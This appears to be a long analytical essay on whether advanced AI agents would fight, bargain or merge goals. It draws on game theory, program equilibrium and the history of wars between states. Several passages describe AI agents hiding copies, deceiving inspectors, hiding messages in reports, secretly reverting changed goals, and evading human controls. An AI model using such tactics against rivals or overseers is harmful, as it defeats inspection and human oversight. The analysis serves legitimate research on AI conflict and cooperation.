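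That last comparison is doubtful. If the attack fails, an agent that spent its time on it has no defence against a victim that now knows its intentions. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* argues more simply that if defence is easier than offence, building defences makes at least as much sense as attacking first. The leader in the model can complete a defence long before B can attack, so it could usually make itself safe from B without a war. It would have reason to attack only if it wanted something a defence can't provide, such as freedom from interference in its projects, or if it doubted that the defence would hold.

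### When the agents do not know who leads

An agent developing in secret may not know whether it is ahead. If A thinks there is an even chance that it leads, it has less reason to expect its attack to succeed than if it were sure of its lead, and it may be attacked first. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that both effects make A more inclined to defend.

An example shows when attacking is the right choice. Victory is worth 1 to A, surviving alongside its rival 0.6 and destruction 0. The leader is 20 days ahead, an attack takes 30 days, and a defence is equally likely to take 5 or 15. The rival will attack if it leads and defend if it follows. If A knows that it leads, attacking is worth 0.8, because it succeeds half the time and both AIs survive otherwise. Defending is worth only 0.6. If A thinks it has an even chance of leading, attacking is worth 0.4, because A will be destroyed if the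 rival is ahead. Defending is then worth 0.45, because a quick defence would sometimes save it.

If a defence always took 15 days, the effect would disappear. A follower would then lose no matter what it did, because its defence would be ready five days too late. Defending would be worth 0.3 to A and attacking 0.5, so A should act as if it were the leader. Uncertainty about who leads therefore encourages defence only if a follower's defence has some chance of being ready in time.

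The paper proposes keeping AI agents uncertain about their own position and their rivals' abilities. The bargaining model would suggest the opposite, because in that model private information is a cause of war. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge this difference and explain that information prevents wars by helping the two sides find and keep a bargain, which their agents can't do. Secrecy that prevents a war between such agents could therefore cause one if they were able to bargain.

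### When there are more than two agents

A leader that wants no capable rivals has to defeat all of them. If it has a 90 per cent chance of defeating each one, and the results are independent, its chance of defeating all of them is 81 per cent against two rivals, 73 per cent against three and 35 per cent against ten. An agent that requires at least an 80 per cent chance of success would attack two rivals but not three.

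More rivals also make each attack slower, because the leader has to divide its resources among them. A failed attack also does the leader more harm, since every survivor may refuse to trade with it or may strike back. An agent with many rivals has more potential attackers, and in the model one completed defence protects it against all of them.

The calculation depends heavily on the results of the attacks being independent. If all the agents ran on similar software, one undiscovered flaw might let the leader disable every rival at once, and its chance of defeating ten would be close to its chance of defeating one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore recommend that AI systems have different weaknesses. They acknowledge that this might make it harder to align all the systems with human interests by the same method.

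They also mention partial victories, though in their model, disabling nine rivals out of ten is a failure. A leader might attack only its one or two closest rivals to lengthen its lead over the rest. Adding more agents would do little to deter such an attack, because the leader would still have only one or two rivals to defeat.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein favour multipolar outcomes because they think humans would be safer. If each new AGI had a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values, a single survivor would probably not share them, but among a large number of survivors about one in ten would. The commenter who suggested looking for the Nash equilibrium argued that this is too optimistic, because alignment methods are likely to work for nearly all systems or for almost none. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that a long war between the survivors could harm humans.

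### One attack, one defence and no second chance

Every version of the model has only one encounter, and its outcome is final. The model defines an attack as permanently disempowering any rival that has not completed a defence, which leaves out the possibility that no such attack exists. If B had working copies in places that A could never find, A's attack time would effectively be infinite and B would always survive.

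A completed defence is just as final in the model, but real defences weaken as attackers find new methods. If A could attack again every year, with a 20 per cent chance of success each time, B would have about an 11 per cent chance of surviving ten years. Many of the model's multipolar outcomes might therefore be temporary. Repeated encounters would also give B a chance to retaliate, which would make a failed attack worse for A and so raise the threshold for attacking. It isn't obvious which of these opposing effects would be stronger.

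The commenter who found the paper too optimistic also expected more realistic models to favour the leader more than this one does. A leader can use its extra information and resources in many ways besides a single attack or defence. For instance, it might buy up the chips that B needs to finish its takeoff, which would lengthen the lag.

### Victory as a matter of odds

In the model so far, an agent that is ready one day sooner is certain to win. Economists who study conflict normally use a contest success function, a formula that turns the two sides' efforts into a probability of victory. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest two such functions as future extensions. If A and B spend computing power x and y on the conflict, the first gives A a probability of victory of

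xᵐ / (xᵐ + yᵐ),

where m measures how decisive an advantage is. With twice B's computing power, A wins with probability 0.67 if m is 1, 0.8 if m is 2 and 0.94 if m is 4. With only 10 per cent more than B, it wins with probability 0.52 if m is 1, and 0.59 even if m is 4. Small leads, which guarantee victory in the original model, are here worth little more than a coin toss.

This formula combines neatly with the threshold for attacking. If A has r times as much computing power as B, attacking pays when

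rᵐ > L / G.

An agent that would lose four times as much by failing as it would gain by winning needs 4 times its rival's computing power if m is 1, 2 times if m is 2, and about 1.4 times if m is 4.

The second function depends on the difference between the two sides instead of the ratio. It gives A a probability of victory of

1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x))),

where k measures how much each extra unit matters. If k is 1, and A has 2 units to B's 1, A wins with probability 0.73. If both grow tenfold, to 20 and 10, A is almost certain to win, although it still has exactly twice as much as B. With the ratio formula, its chance would not have changed.

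Under either formula, the shape of takeoff matters because the odds depend on how capable the two agents are, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept. It has no effect in the original model, where only the timing of attack and defence matters. Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a takeoff which starts slowly and then speeds up would widen the gap between competitors. In his example, two projects each need a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence, and one is six months ahead. Progress is slow for the first nine months and very fast for the last three, so the leader finishes three months before its rival reaches the fast stage.

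### Why the agents in the model do not bargain

The most important premise is that the two agents can't reach an agreement. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend it with two of Fearon's explanations for war. The agents would have private information and reasons to lie about it, and neither could trust the other to keep an agreement. B would gain nothing by making concessions, because A would still benefit from attacking afterwards. They add that if capability grows at least steadily, A's chance of victory will stay the same or rise, so any concession would only make a later attack more tempting.

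The second half of this defence, that A's chance of victory never falls, is weaker than the first. It is true for the difference formula, or if both agents grow by a constant percentage, but not for steady growth in general. Suppose each agent gains one unit of capability a month and B is a month behind. After two months A has twice as much capability as B, but after 20 months it has only about 5 per cent more. By the ratio formula with m equal to 1, A's chance of victory falls from 0.67 to 0.51 over that period.

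If A's chance of victory never falls, A has no reason to attack as soon as it can, and could use the time to collect concessions. A would need to hurry only if B were about to complete a defence or catch up, but then B would have something to offer, such as a promise to stop short of building its own means of attack. A might not be able to believe that promise, and this commitment problem may or may not have a solution.

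Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make an exception for agents designed to tell the truth and keep their bargains, but say that such agents would not be maximising expected utility. This seems mistaken, because an agent can value keeping its promises and still maximise expected utility. They also accept that A might keep an agreement if the gains from trade were large, and that the outcome would then more often be multipolar.

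The commenter who raised the Nash equilibrium also objected to the ban on bargaining, because attacks and defences use up resources and AI agents might be able to make unbreakable agreements. Several agents bound in this way would act like one agent pursuing a compromise between their goals, so the world would behave as if it were unipolar even though no agent had been eliminated.

Goldstein, one of the two philosophers, later stopped assuming that bargaining is impossible. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, he applies the bargaining model to a possible war between AGI and humans. He argues that information failures and commitment problems are especially likely there, partly because people find it hard to measure what an AI system can do or to interpret how it works. Two AI agents might understand each other better, so his argument does not necessarily apply to them.

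### How far ahead the leading systems are

Of the three times that decide the outcome, only the lag has been even roughly measured. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the leading model in 2026 keeps its lead for a median of about seven weeks. It estimates that open models, which anyone can download and run, lag by about four months.

Suppose B lags by seven weeks and needs three more weeks to defend itself. A would have to plan and carry out a permanently disabling attack in under ten weeks. If the lag were four months, A would have about 20 weeks. In both cases, A would easily win if the attack took days and fail if it took a year. Nobody has measured how long such an attack would take, so data on the lag alone can't show whether A would win.

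The contest functions make a short lead look less decisive. If the capability that decides a war doubled every four months, a seven-week lead would make A about 1.3 times as strong as B. By the ratio formula, A's chance of victory would be 57 per cent if m is 1 and 75 per cent if m is 4. Neither would be enough for an agent with a threshold of 80 per cent. A four-month lead would raise these chances to 67 and 94 per cent. The value of m, which sets how decisive an advantage is, would therefore matter more than which of the two lags was right. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge (2026) also cites narrow gaps between competitors, physical limits on hardware and diminishing returns to intelligence as reasons to expect several powerful AI agents instead of one.

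But Epoch AI's figures are weak evidence about the lag in the model. That lag is a delay between two agents that pursue their own goals, whereas the figures compare AI systems that companies have released. A company may use a system internally for months before releasing it, so the most capable system at any moment might not be on the market. The system that displaces the leader can also come from the same company, in which case a tenure of seven weeks is weak evidence of how far behind the other companies are.

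Test scores also don't measure the resources behind each system. Someone who downloads an open model four months after the leader reached the same level may be able to run a few copies, while the leading company can run a very large number. In a conflict, the difference in copies could matter much more than the four-month delay.

Companies also stay close in capability for reasons that might not apply to autonomous agents. They hire one another's staff, read the same research and buy chips from the same suppliers. To stay ahead, a leading agent could keep its methods secret and use its own abilities to improve itself, so its lead might grow from weeks to years. But if someone stole a copy of the leader's weights and retrained it to serve other goals, the leader would have a rival with almost no lag.

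## Whether AI agents could agree not to fight

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's agents fight partly because the model includes no way for them to bargain. Other researchers think advanced AI agents could be much better than governments at making and keeping agreements. If so, they might avoid many of the wars that private information and commitment problems cause between states.

### The argument that capable agents would settle

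The optimistic argument runs as follows:

1. War destroys part of what two agents are fighting over, and capable agents know this.
2. Each agent can inspect the other well enough to learn how strong it is and what it wants.
3. Each agent can bind itself to an agreement in a way that the other can check.
4. Two such agents will therefore find a division that both prefer to war, and keep to it.

The natural way for agents to divide what they would have fought over is to give each the share it would have won on average in a war, without the losses from fighting. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, suggest that two parties about to fight over territory could instead draw lots for it, with each party as likely to win the draw as it was to win the war.

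If agents could inspect one another, they would have no private information, and binding promises would solve their commitment problems. People can't inspect one another or bind themselves very well, but programs can in principle be fully transparent to one another (*Math for AI safety*, 2026). *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) treats perfect transparency and commitment as an upper limit on how well agents could cooperate, and notes that current systems do not have these abilities.

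### Merging two goals

Two agents might also stop being rivals. Clifton describes a "value handshake", in which they jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Once the successor controls everything they own, neither has the means to break the agreement.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an alliance between an agent that wants only paperclips and one that wants only thumbtacks. Both change their goals to give the two products equal weight, because each expects the alliance to make more of its own product than it could alone.

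The wording of the joint goal matters a great deal. If the merged agents simply add up paperclips and thumbtacks, and thumbtacks use slightly less steel, they will make only thumbtacks. One solution is to maximise

P^0.6 × T^0.4,

where P is the number of paperclips and T the number of thumbtacks. An agent with this goal spends 60 per cent of its resources on paperclips, whatever each product costs to make. The exponents can therefore match the two sides' chances in a war.

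A later bargain could undo the merger. Miller and colleagues imagine a third agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless the allies adopt its goal. The allies agree because, under their merged goal, the thumbtacks saved by avoiding war outweigh the lost paperclips. The original paperclip maker has agreed to two changes, each sensible at the time, and now works to rid the universe of paperclips. It could have protected itself with a rule against any further change that would be a loss under its original goal. But its ally would want to be sure that the rule did not make it easier for the paperclip maker to drop thumbtacks from the merged goal.

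The handover to a successor is also dangerous, because if A hands over its computers before B does, B can seize them or attack. Small alternating transfers would reduce this risk, as with other concessions. A and B would also have to agree that the successor had the goal they had written down, which raises the inspection problem again.

### Why capable agents might still fight

Clifton discusses these hopes in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, a series of posts by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022). They ask how rational agents could end up with one outcome when another would have been better for all of them. They believe their list of causes is complete, apart from a few implausible cases, though they defend this only informally. The table lists the causes with examples.

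| Cause | Illustration | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Private information that an agent can't or won't disclose | B hides how many working copies it has | A way to disclose strength safely |
| Inability to commit | A growing agent can't promise restraint | Binding promises |
| An indivisible prize and no way to draw lots | Only one agent can control a unique site | A lottery whose result binds the loser |
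| Settling into a bad pattern when a better one is available | Both stay armed because each expects the other to | Communication |
| Miscoordination | Each commits itself to demanding 60 per cent | Fallback procedures, which may fail |
| Fear that the other side punishes cooperation | A attacks because it expects B to treat peaceful agents worse | Evidence that B would not do so |

Miscoordination is the main addition to Fearon's account. Fearon assumed that two sides would find a good, stable settlement if one were available. Clifton and his co-authors assume only that each agent does the best it can given its beliefs about the other, which can be wrong. Clifton and his co-authors consider the last cause in the table implausible but possible.

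All of these causes rest on the assumption that some settlement would be better for both sides than war. Clifton separately argues that a war that looks wasteful to people may not be wasteful by the standards of extremely spiteful or unforgiving agents. He also cites a model in which a minority of unforgiving bargainers survives evolutionary competition because being more rational has disadvantages. Inspection does not help such agents settle, because there is no division both would accept.

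### Agents that read each other's code

Tennenholtz's idea of program equilibrium (2004) shows how a binding promise between two programs could work. Suppose A and B face the same choice as in the Hobbesian trap, where an agent that attacks a peaceful rival wins with probability 0.8, except that neither has a private penalty for attacking. The table lists A's result first, then B's.

| | B keeps the peace | B attacks |
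|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the peace** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.6 |
| **A attacks** | 0.6, 0 | 0.3, 0.3 |

A and B each do better by attacking, whatever the other does. So both attack and get 0.3, although peace would have given each of them 0.5. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard model of two sides that would both gain from cooperating but each have a reason not to. An unconditional promise to keep the peace hurts the side that makes it, because its rival can then attack safely. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) explains that a conditional promise to cooperate if and only if the other side does would solve the problem.

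In Tennenholtz's version, each side submits a program that reads the other side's program before acting. Suppose A submits a program with this rule: "If the other program is identical to this one, keep the peace; otherwise attack." If B submits the same program, both keep the peace. Otherwise, A's program attacks and B gets at most 0.3. Neither can gain by changing its program, so peace is stable even though the two meet only once. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces this rule to work by McAfee in 1984.

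However, the rule is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that adding a comment to one program would make the other treat it as an enemy, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Two AI agents from different developers would never have identical code.

A better rule is to decide based on what the other program will do. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes programs that cooperate without having identical code and never cooperate with a program that attacks. One such program searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will not attack, and attacks if it finds none.

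Two such programs can keep the peace if they search long enough for a proof, even though each seems to need a proof about the other before it can act. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Let X be the statement that both programs keep the peace. If there were a proof of X, both programs would find it and keep the peace, so X would be true. This reasoning proves the statement "if X is provable, then X is true". Löb's theorem says that a system able to prove a statement of this form can also prove X itself, so both programs can find a proof of X and act on it. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) have since checked results of this kind by computer in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*.

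Another approach is for A to simulate B, but B's program may simulate A, which simulates B, without end. A program can avoid this by keeping the peace without simulating the other in a small fraction of cases. If the fraction is 5 per cent, the chain of simulations stops after about 20 steps on average. An attacker that exploits those unchecked cases gets about 0.32 on average, compared with 0.5 from peace.

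These methods have worked less well in practice than in theory. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analysing other programs was so unreliable in a 2013 tournament that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. Language models are better at this analysis. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) reports that the best models scored above 85 per cent on a test of reasoning about such programs. But those programs were explicit strategies written in Python, and a model that can understand one can't necessarily predict what another language model would do.

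Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that get only partial information about each other. In their simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that could remain stable and the amount that arose when more successful programs spread through a population. This suggests that imperfect inspection is still useful, although the programs came from a fixed list that both sides knew.

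### Whether the inspected code is the code that runs

An agent could show its rival a peaceful program and run a different one. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that an agent may not be able to inspect all of another's code, and the other may change the code afterward. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that revealing source code may be impractical and different ways of writing commitments may be incompatible.

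The problem would be worse for systems like today's, because researchers can't yet reliably work out an AI system's goals from its weights. Even if A could work out B's goals perfectly from its weights, B might have another copy with different instructions in a data centre that A did not know about. A would have to inspect enough of B's computers to be sure that the rest could not be used for an attack.

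Inspection doesn't have to catch every deception, however. In the table's example, B gets 0.5 by keeping the peace honestly. If it prepares a secret attack, it gets 0.6 when A fails to notice and 0.3 when A notices and attacks too. B therefore does better by keeping the peace if A catches more than a third of such attempts. Inspection must be much more reliable if B also has a motive to eliminate A. If the victor gains an extra 0.25 from its rival's absence, B gets 0.8 from an undetected attack and 0.425 from an open war, so A must catch more than 80 per cent of attempts.

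### Revealing strength without revealing a weakness

Like Japan in 1904, an agent may be unable to prove its strength without helping its rival. DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt an example in which one country does not know whether another's army is weak or strong. The second country also has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors who came to assess its army would discover which.

In a simple example, B would win a war with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting. A thinks there is a one-in-four chance that B is strong. A strong B needs at least 0.6 of the prize to accept peace, and a weak B needs at least 0.2. A could offer 0.6 and be sure of keeping 0.4, but offering 0.2 is worth 0.65 to A on average because B is probably weak. If A offers 0.2 and B is strong, B rejects the offer and they fight.

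A strong B could let in inspectors and ask for 0.65, which would leave A with 0.35. That is better for both than war, which is worth 0.6 to B and 0.2 to A. But suppose an attack on the weak point would reduce B's payoff by 0.2. B would then get 0.45, so it keeps the inspectors out and fights.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is to make disclosure conditional. Each agent submits a commitment device, such as a program, that can read the other's. B's device reveals B's private information only if A's device commits A to the agreed division and to not exploiting the weak point. Otherwise, B reveals nothing and treats A as an opponent. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents with such devices can reach any feasible division that gives each side at least what it could secure if the other tried to punish it. These divisions always include some that waste nothing.

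Copying could make this easier. Clifton suggests that two agents could let copies of themselves inspect each other and report back only what the agents need for a bargain. A and B might each put a copy on the same sealed computer. The copies would examine each other, agree on B's chance of victory, send out only that number and then be erased, so A would not learn B's weak point.

Neither agent could easily be sure that the computer was sealed, or that the other's copy was genuine. A might also have trained its copy to hide a message in the number it sent out. Clifton accepts that restricting what an agent discloses may be difficult. He adds that the only way to find out how willing very complex agents are to fight may be to simulate what they would do, which would take a lot of computing power.

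When agents can prove how strong they are, even those that would prefer to say nothing can come under pressure to reveal their strength. The strongest agents gain by revealing theirs. Rivals then assume that those who stay silent are weaker, so the next strongest also reveal theirs, and so on. Economists call this unravelling. It can prevent wars that arise from bluffing, but it leaves weak agents exposed.

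Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves a strong castle alone, destroys a weak one, and raids just the surrounding fields if it can't tell which it faces. Suppose the defender loses 100 if the castle is destroyed and 20 if the fields are raided. A defender known to be honest will announce that its castle is strong whenever this is true, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. Its average loss is 50. A known liar is always raided, so it loses only 20. An agent in this position would choose to stay hard to read even if it could become transparent.

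Inspection can also make threats easier, because an agent that can predict exactly when its rival will give in knows how much it can demand. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes earlier findings that agents able to simulate each other cooperate when distrust is the only obstacle, but may do worse in other cases because simulation makes new threats possible.

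### Changing goals to become trustworthy

An agent whose promises aren't credible could change what it wants so that it no longer has a reason to break them. Suppose A promises to share a power station with B if B disarms. Once B has disarmed, A would do better to keep the power station for itself, and B knows this. If A first changed its goals so that breaking the promise would be worse for it than giving up B's share of the electricity, B could safely disarm.

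An agent might further its current goal by adopting a different one. Omohundro expected agents to protect their goals, but made an exception for cases where revealing a changed goal would affect how others behave. Miller and colleagues develop this exception. The change has to serve the agent's old goal, which will usually happen only if the agent cares how others treat it and they can observe at least part of what it wants. Acting as if it had the new goal would not be enough, because the others would expect it to stop once stopping served its old goal better.

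But A could arrange to change back, for example by hiding a program that restores its old goal after B has disarmed. Until then, A would sincerely have the new goal, so an inspection of its motives would find nothing wrong. A might even search its own code for such a program, since its new goal gives it a reason to prevent the reversal. Miller and colleagues point out that B would know about the danger of a reversal and trust the change less. The effort needed to guard against a reversal also makes the change less attractive to A.

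Being able to change goals also weakens reputation as a reason to keep promises. An agent with fixed goals that cheats one partner will find it hard to gain the trust of the next, but an agent that can change its goals could cheat and then make itself trustworthy again. However, if agents could easily make themselves honest, refusing to do so would be evidence that they planned to cheat.

An agent that will soon be too powerful for others to harm has little reason to change its goals, because it won't need their trust for long. Changing goals to win trust therefore works best between agents that expect to depend on each other for a long time. It works less well for a rising agent that believes it can get through its vulnerable period without concessions, even though such an agent is one of the most likely targets of a preventive attack.

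### Demands that collide

An agent that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. Miller and colleagues describe two agents that must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that has changed its goals so that it would rather get nothing than less than $80 will probably get $80 from a partner willing to accept $20. If both agents have made this change, they can't agree on a split and get nothing.

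Agents that can read each other's code may still go to war if each has to choose its program before seeing the other's. Suppose A and B are competing for a resource worth 1. Each has an equal chance of winning a war and would lose 0.1 by fighting, so war is worth 0.4 to each. A flexible agent splits the resource equally with another flexible agent, but accepts 0.42 if its rival refuses to take less than 0.58. A firm agent always demands 0.58, so two firm agents go to war.

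Being firm gains an agent 0.08 if its rival is flexible and loses it only 0.02 if its rival is firm. An agent therefore does better by being firm if it thinks its rival has more than a 20 per cent chance of being flexible. Both agents may reasonably believe this and be wrong. If each side lost 0.3 from war instead, being firm would be better only when the rival had more than about a 73 per cent chance of being flexible. Very destructive wars therefore discourage stubborn demands, while the less destructive software wars that AI agents might fight would encourage them.

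DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé propose that agents add a renegotiation procedure to their programs. Each program first checks whether the other can also renegotiate, then works out what the two would do by default. If their default demands are incompatible and both programs accept the same less harmful alternative, they switch to it. Otherwise they follow their original instructions. An agent that renegotiates can still make the same opening demand, so it loses nothing as long as rivals don't respond to its willingness to renegotiate by demanding more.

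The agents may disagree about the alternative as well, so DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program name a set of alternatives it would accept. They show that, under certain assumptions about what the agents believe, each agent can secure at least as much as it would get from its least favorable efficient settlement. A settlement is efficient if neither agent could do better without the other doing worse. In their example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their employers. Each efficient time is worth 3 to one employer and 1 to the other, and failing to meet is worth 0 to both. Renegotiation guarantees each employer at least 1.

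This guarantee is less helpful when agents are dividing a prize. If the only possible settlements gave each agent between 0.42 and 0.58, renegotiation would guarantee each at least 0.42, slightly more than the 0.4 it could expect from war. But if they could divide the prize in any way, an agent's worst efficient settlement would give it nothing. The guarantee would then be worth less than war and would not rule war out. The results also assume that each program can read the other exactly and that both agents agree to take part.

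A disagreement about fairness can have the same effect as a greedy demand. If A would win a war with probability 0.6, it may consider a 60 per cent share fair, while B may insist on equal shares because neither has a better claim. Clifton mentions a method by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky for agents with different standards of fairness. An agent that receives an unfair demand accepts it rarely enough that the other gains nothing by making it. In the example with equal chances of winning and costs of 0.1, an agent that considers half fair could accept a demand for 0.58 a little under 56 per cent of the time, so its rival would get slightly less than 0.5 on average. The method discourages exploitation, but if both sides sincerely hold different standards, they will still fight in more than two cases out of five.

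Making AI agents better at commitment might therefore increase the danger. Clifton warns that if threats become somewhat more credible, agents may make them more often, and losses from conflict could rise overall. To support this, he cites unpublished modelling that others can't easily check. Hammond and colleagues list extortion and mistaken, inflexible commitments among the risks from AI agents, along with the failure to make useful agreements. Their proposed research directions include both limiting agents' power to commit themselves and making agents more transparent to each other.

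### Inspections, treaties and hostages between states

States have some of the same devices in cruder forms. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites and watched missiles being destroyed. They could count launchers, but they could not learn from an inspection what either government would do if it found a way to win. AI agents would have an advantage over states if they could inspect each other's goals directly.

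Rulers also used hostages to discourage each other from breaking promises, but this did not always work. In 1526 King Francis I of France gained his release from Spanish captivity by signing a treaty and handing over two of his sons. Once home, he rejected the treaty, and his sons remained prisoners for about four years.

To back a promise not to fight, an AI agent could offer a rival control of some of its own machines that it needs, such as its main power supply. A copy of itself would be a poor substitute, because an agent with a thousand copies might not mind losing one. Allies and institutions can punish states for breaking agreements, but two AI agents with no powerful third party to fear would face no such punishment from outside.

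### Whether the means of agreement would arrive in time

AI agents may gain the abilities that make war tempting before those that make agreements reliable. Clifton expects that early AGIs, or even less capable systems, might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect a rival's mind or design a trustworthy successor. Until then, they might be little better than people at making reliable agreements.

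Suppose A will be able to disable B on day 40, but the two need until day 90 to develop a reliable inspection method. For the 50 days in between, neither can use inspection to prove that it won't attack, so the agreement they could make on day 90 doesn't protect them yet. They might still survive this period if hidden copies made a first strike unreliable, or if a third party could punish the attacker.

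An agent that tries to become transparent sooner may also fall behind. Clifton notes that designing a more transparent successor could take time and resources that a rival spends on gaining an advantage. If agent A spends 20 days making its code easier to inspect while agent B prepares an attack, A's openness makes it an easier target. Both could pause other work at the same time, but each would need a way to check that the other had paused.

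For an agreement to prevent an attack at such a moment, several conditions would have to hold:

- There is a division that both agents prefer to war, including whatever either would gain from its rival's absence.
- Each can learn enough about the other's strength and goals without gaining the means to defeat it.
- Each can detect hidden copies and later changes reliably enough to make cheating unprofitable.
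- The agreement binds the agents that will exist later, including successors and modified versions.
- The agents have not already committed themselves to incompatible demands.
- They can complete the agreement before either has a good opportunity to strike.

People could help with some of these conditions while they still control the computers that AI agents run on. A company or public body that both sides trusted could inspect the computers and disclose only the facts needed for an agreement. It could also shut down an agent that broke its promise. The directions Hammond and colleagues suggest include institutions and keeping people involved in decisions. Such arrangements would not require agents to understand each other's minds, but they would work only while the agents could not seize or evade the inspectors' controls.

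## Whether a war between AI agents would be total

Two AI agents that start fighting can still stop before one destroys the other. Most wars between states end in a settlement, usually within months. Whether AI agents would also stop depends on what leads states to stop and how much of that would apply to software agents.

### Why most wars between states stop early

*Logics of War* (Weisiger, 2013) sorts the wars between states since the Napoleonic Wars by whether they lasted more than a year and how quickly soldiers died.

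| Type of war | Examples | Share of wars | Share of battle deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, low intensity | Falklands, Kosovo | 43% | 2% |
| Short, high intensity | Winter War, 1991 Gulf War | 29% | 3% |
| Long, low intensity | Vietnam | 18% | 9% |
| Long, high intensity | World wars, Iran–Iraq | 10% | 86% |

The median war lasted about four months. One reason wars end this soon is that battles show both sides how strong they are. Suppose A thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it is the stronger side, and the stronger side wins 70 per cent of battles. If A loses the first battle, it should lower its estimate to 63 per cent, and if it loses three in a row, to 24 per cent. By then it will accept terms it would have refused at the start. Weisiger explains the 1991 Gulf War this way. The two sides disagreed about their relative strength or resolve, and Iraq made concessions quickly once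 the fighting had shown its mistake.

AI agents would need several battles to learn their relative strength this way. If a single cyberattack could disable an agent, it would discover its weakness only when it had nothing left to bargain with. If the war consisted of raids on separate data centres, both agents would have more chances to revise their estimates and stop fighting.

Some leaders start wars that serve their own interests more than their people's. Weisiger finds that these wars stay limited because the public or other officials eventually refuse to continue them, and he counts the Falklands War among them. An AI agent has no public, so it would have no reason to start a war to distract people from its failures, but there would also be no voters to remove it for continuing a bad war.

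Fear of retaliation also restrains states. In 1962 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed attacking an enemy's forces but not its population, so that the enemy would have a reason to spare American cities. Such restraint lasts only while each side has something to lose and some way to strike back. An AI agent that had lost every machine it could attack with could no longer protect its other machines by threatening to retaliate.

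Other states may also step in. Prussia's war with Austria in 1866 lasted less than two months, and Weisiger notes that the possibility of French or Russian intervention heavily influenced the Prussian leader, Bismarck. In 1950 President Truman decided to conquer North Korea, but gave up that aim after China entered the war.

Today, even a state that loses a war badly usually survives. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal found in *State Death* (2007) that conquest often eliminated states before 1945 but has very rarely done so since. She attributes much of the change to a norm against conquest that the United States and other powers have supported. After Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, for example, a coalition drove the Iraqi army out and restored Kuwait's government. But the norm protects states because powerful countries are willing to enforce it, and no one has yet set up anything similar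 for AI agents.

### Wars fought because no settlement can be trusted

Some governments keep fighting when they are losing, or when they could get acceptable terms. Reiter (2010) argues in *How Wars End* that they do this because they fear the enemy would break any peace agreement. Such a government may seek absolute victory so that it can annex the enemy, occupy its territory or replace its government, which would leave the enemy unable to break an agreement.

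In a summary of the book for the website Rorotoko, Reiter describes Britain's choice in May 1940. As France was falling, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, urged Churchill to negotiate with Germany. Churchill expected Hitler to demand the British navy and colonies, which would have left Britain unable to resist further demands. Distrust led Lincoln to a similar decision in the summer of 1864, when he seemed certain to lose the coming election unless he made peace and gave up the emancipation of the Confederacy's slaves. He refused because he feared that backing down would encourage the Southern states to break any agreement and demand full independence.

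Weisiger gives a similar account of wars that begin because one side fears decline. Fighting corrects mistaken beliefs about strength, but it doesn't make a growing rival's promises more reliable. In the simplest models, a round of fighting either decides the war or leaves both sides with the same choice. Past losses don't affect that choice, so if fighting was rational in the first round, it is still rational in the second.

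Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, also finds that private information often explains long wars poorly. Fearon, in *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, notes that in many wars both sides go for long periods without making a serious offer. This is hard to explain if they are fighting only to learn what terms the other will accept.

A side that fears decline usually has to win a lot before it feels safe. Germany's victory over Russia at Tannenberg in 1914, for example, barely reduced the large population behind Russia's growing power. Germany got what it wanted only in 1918, when Russia gave up Finland, the Baltic states, Poland, Belarus and Ukraine after years of defeats.

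In Weisiger's data, the more the balance of power between two sides had changed in the ten years before a war, the more destructive the war tended to be, mainly because the two sides took longer to settle. But past changes are an imperfect measure of the fear of future decline. The measure does not capture Britain's fear before the Crimean War that Russia would seize Constantinople, and it gives a high score to the war between Vietnam and Cambodia, although there is no clear evidence that either side feared decline.

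A war can also be total without being very destructive. The United States overthrew the Iraqi government within weeks in 2003, and most of the country's people survived. Weisiger accepts that a preventive war can end quickly if one side wins decisively. A war between AI agents might likewise be short and damage few machines, yet leave the loser with nothing.

### When the victim decides that its attacker will never stop

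The most extreme cases in Weisiger's book are wars in which one side refuses to negotiate and insists on unconditional surrender, even when victory is uncertain and losses are high. He finds only four such wars since 1816: the Paraguayan War of the 1860s, the Iran–Iraq War, and the Second World War in Europe and in the Pacific, which he counts separately. In all four, the side that insisted on surrender was the one that had been attacked.

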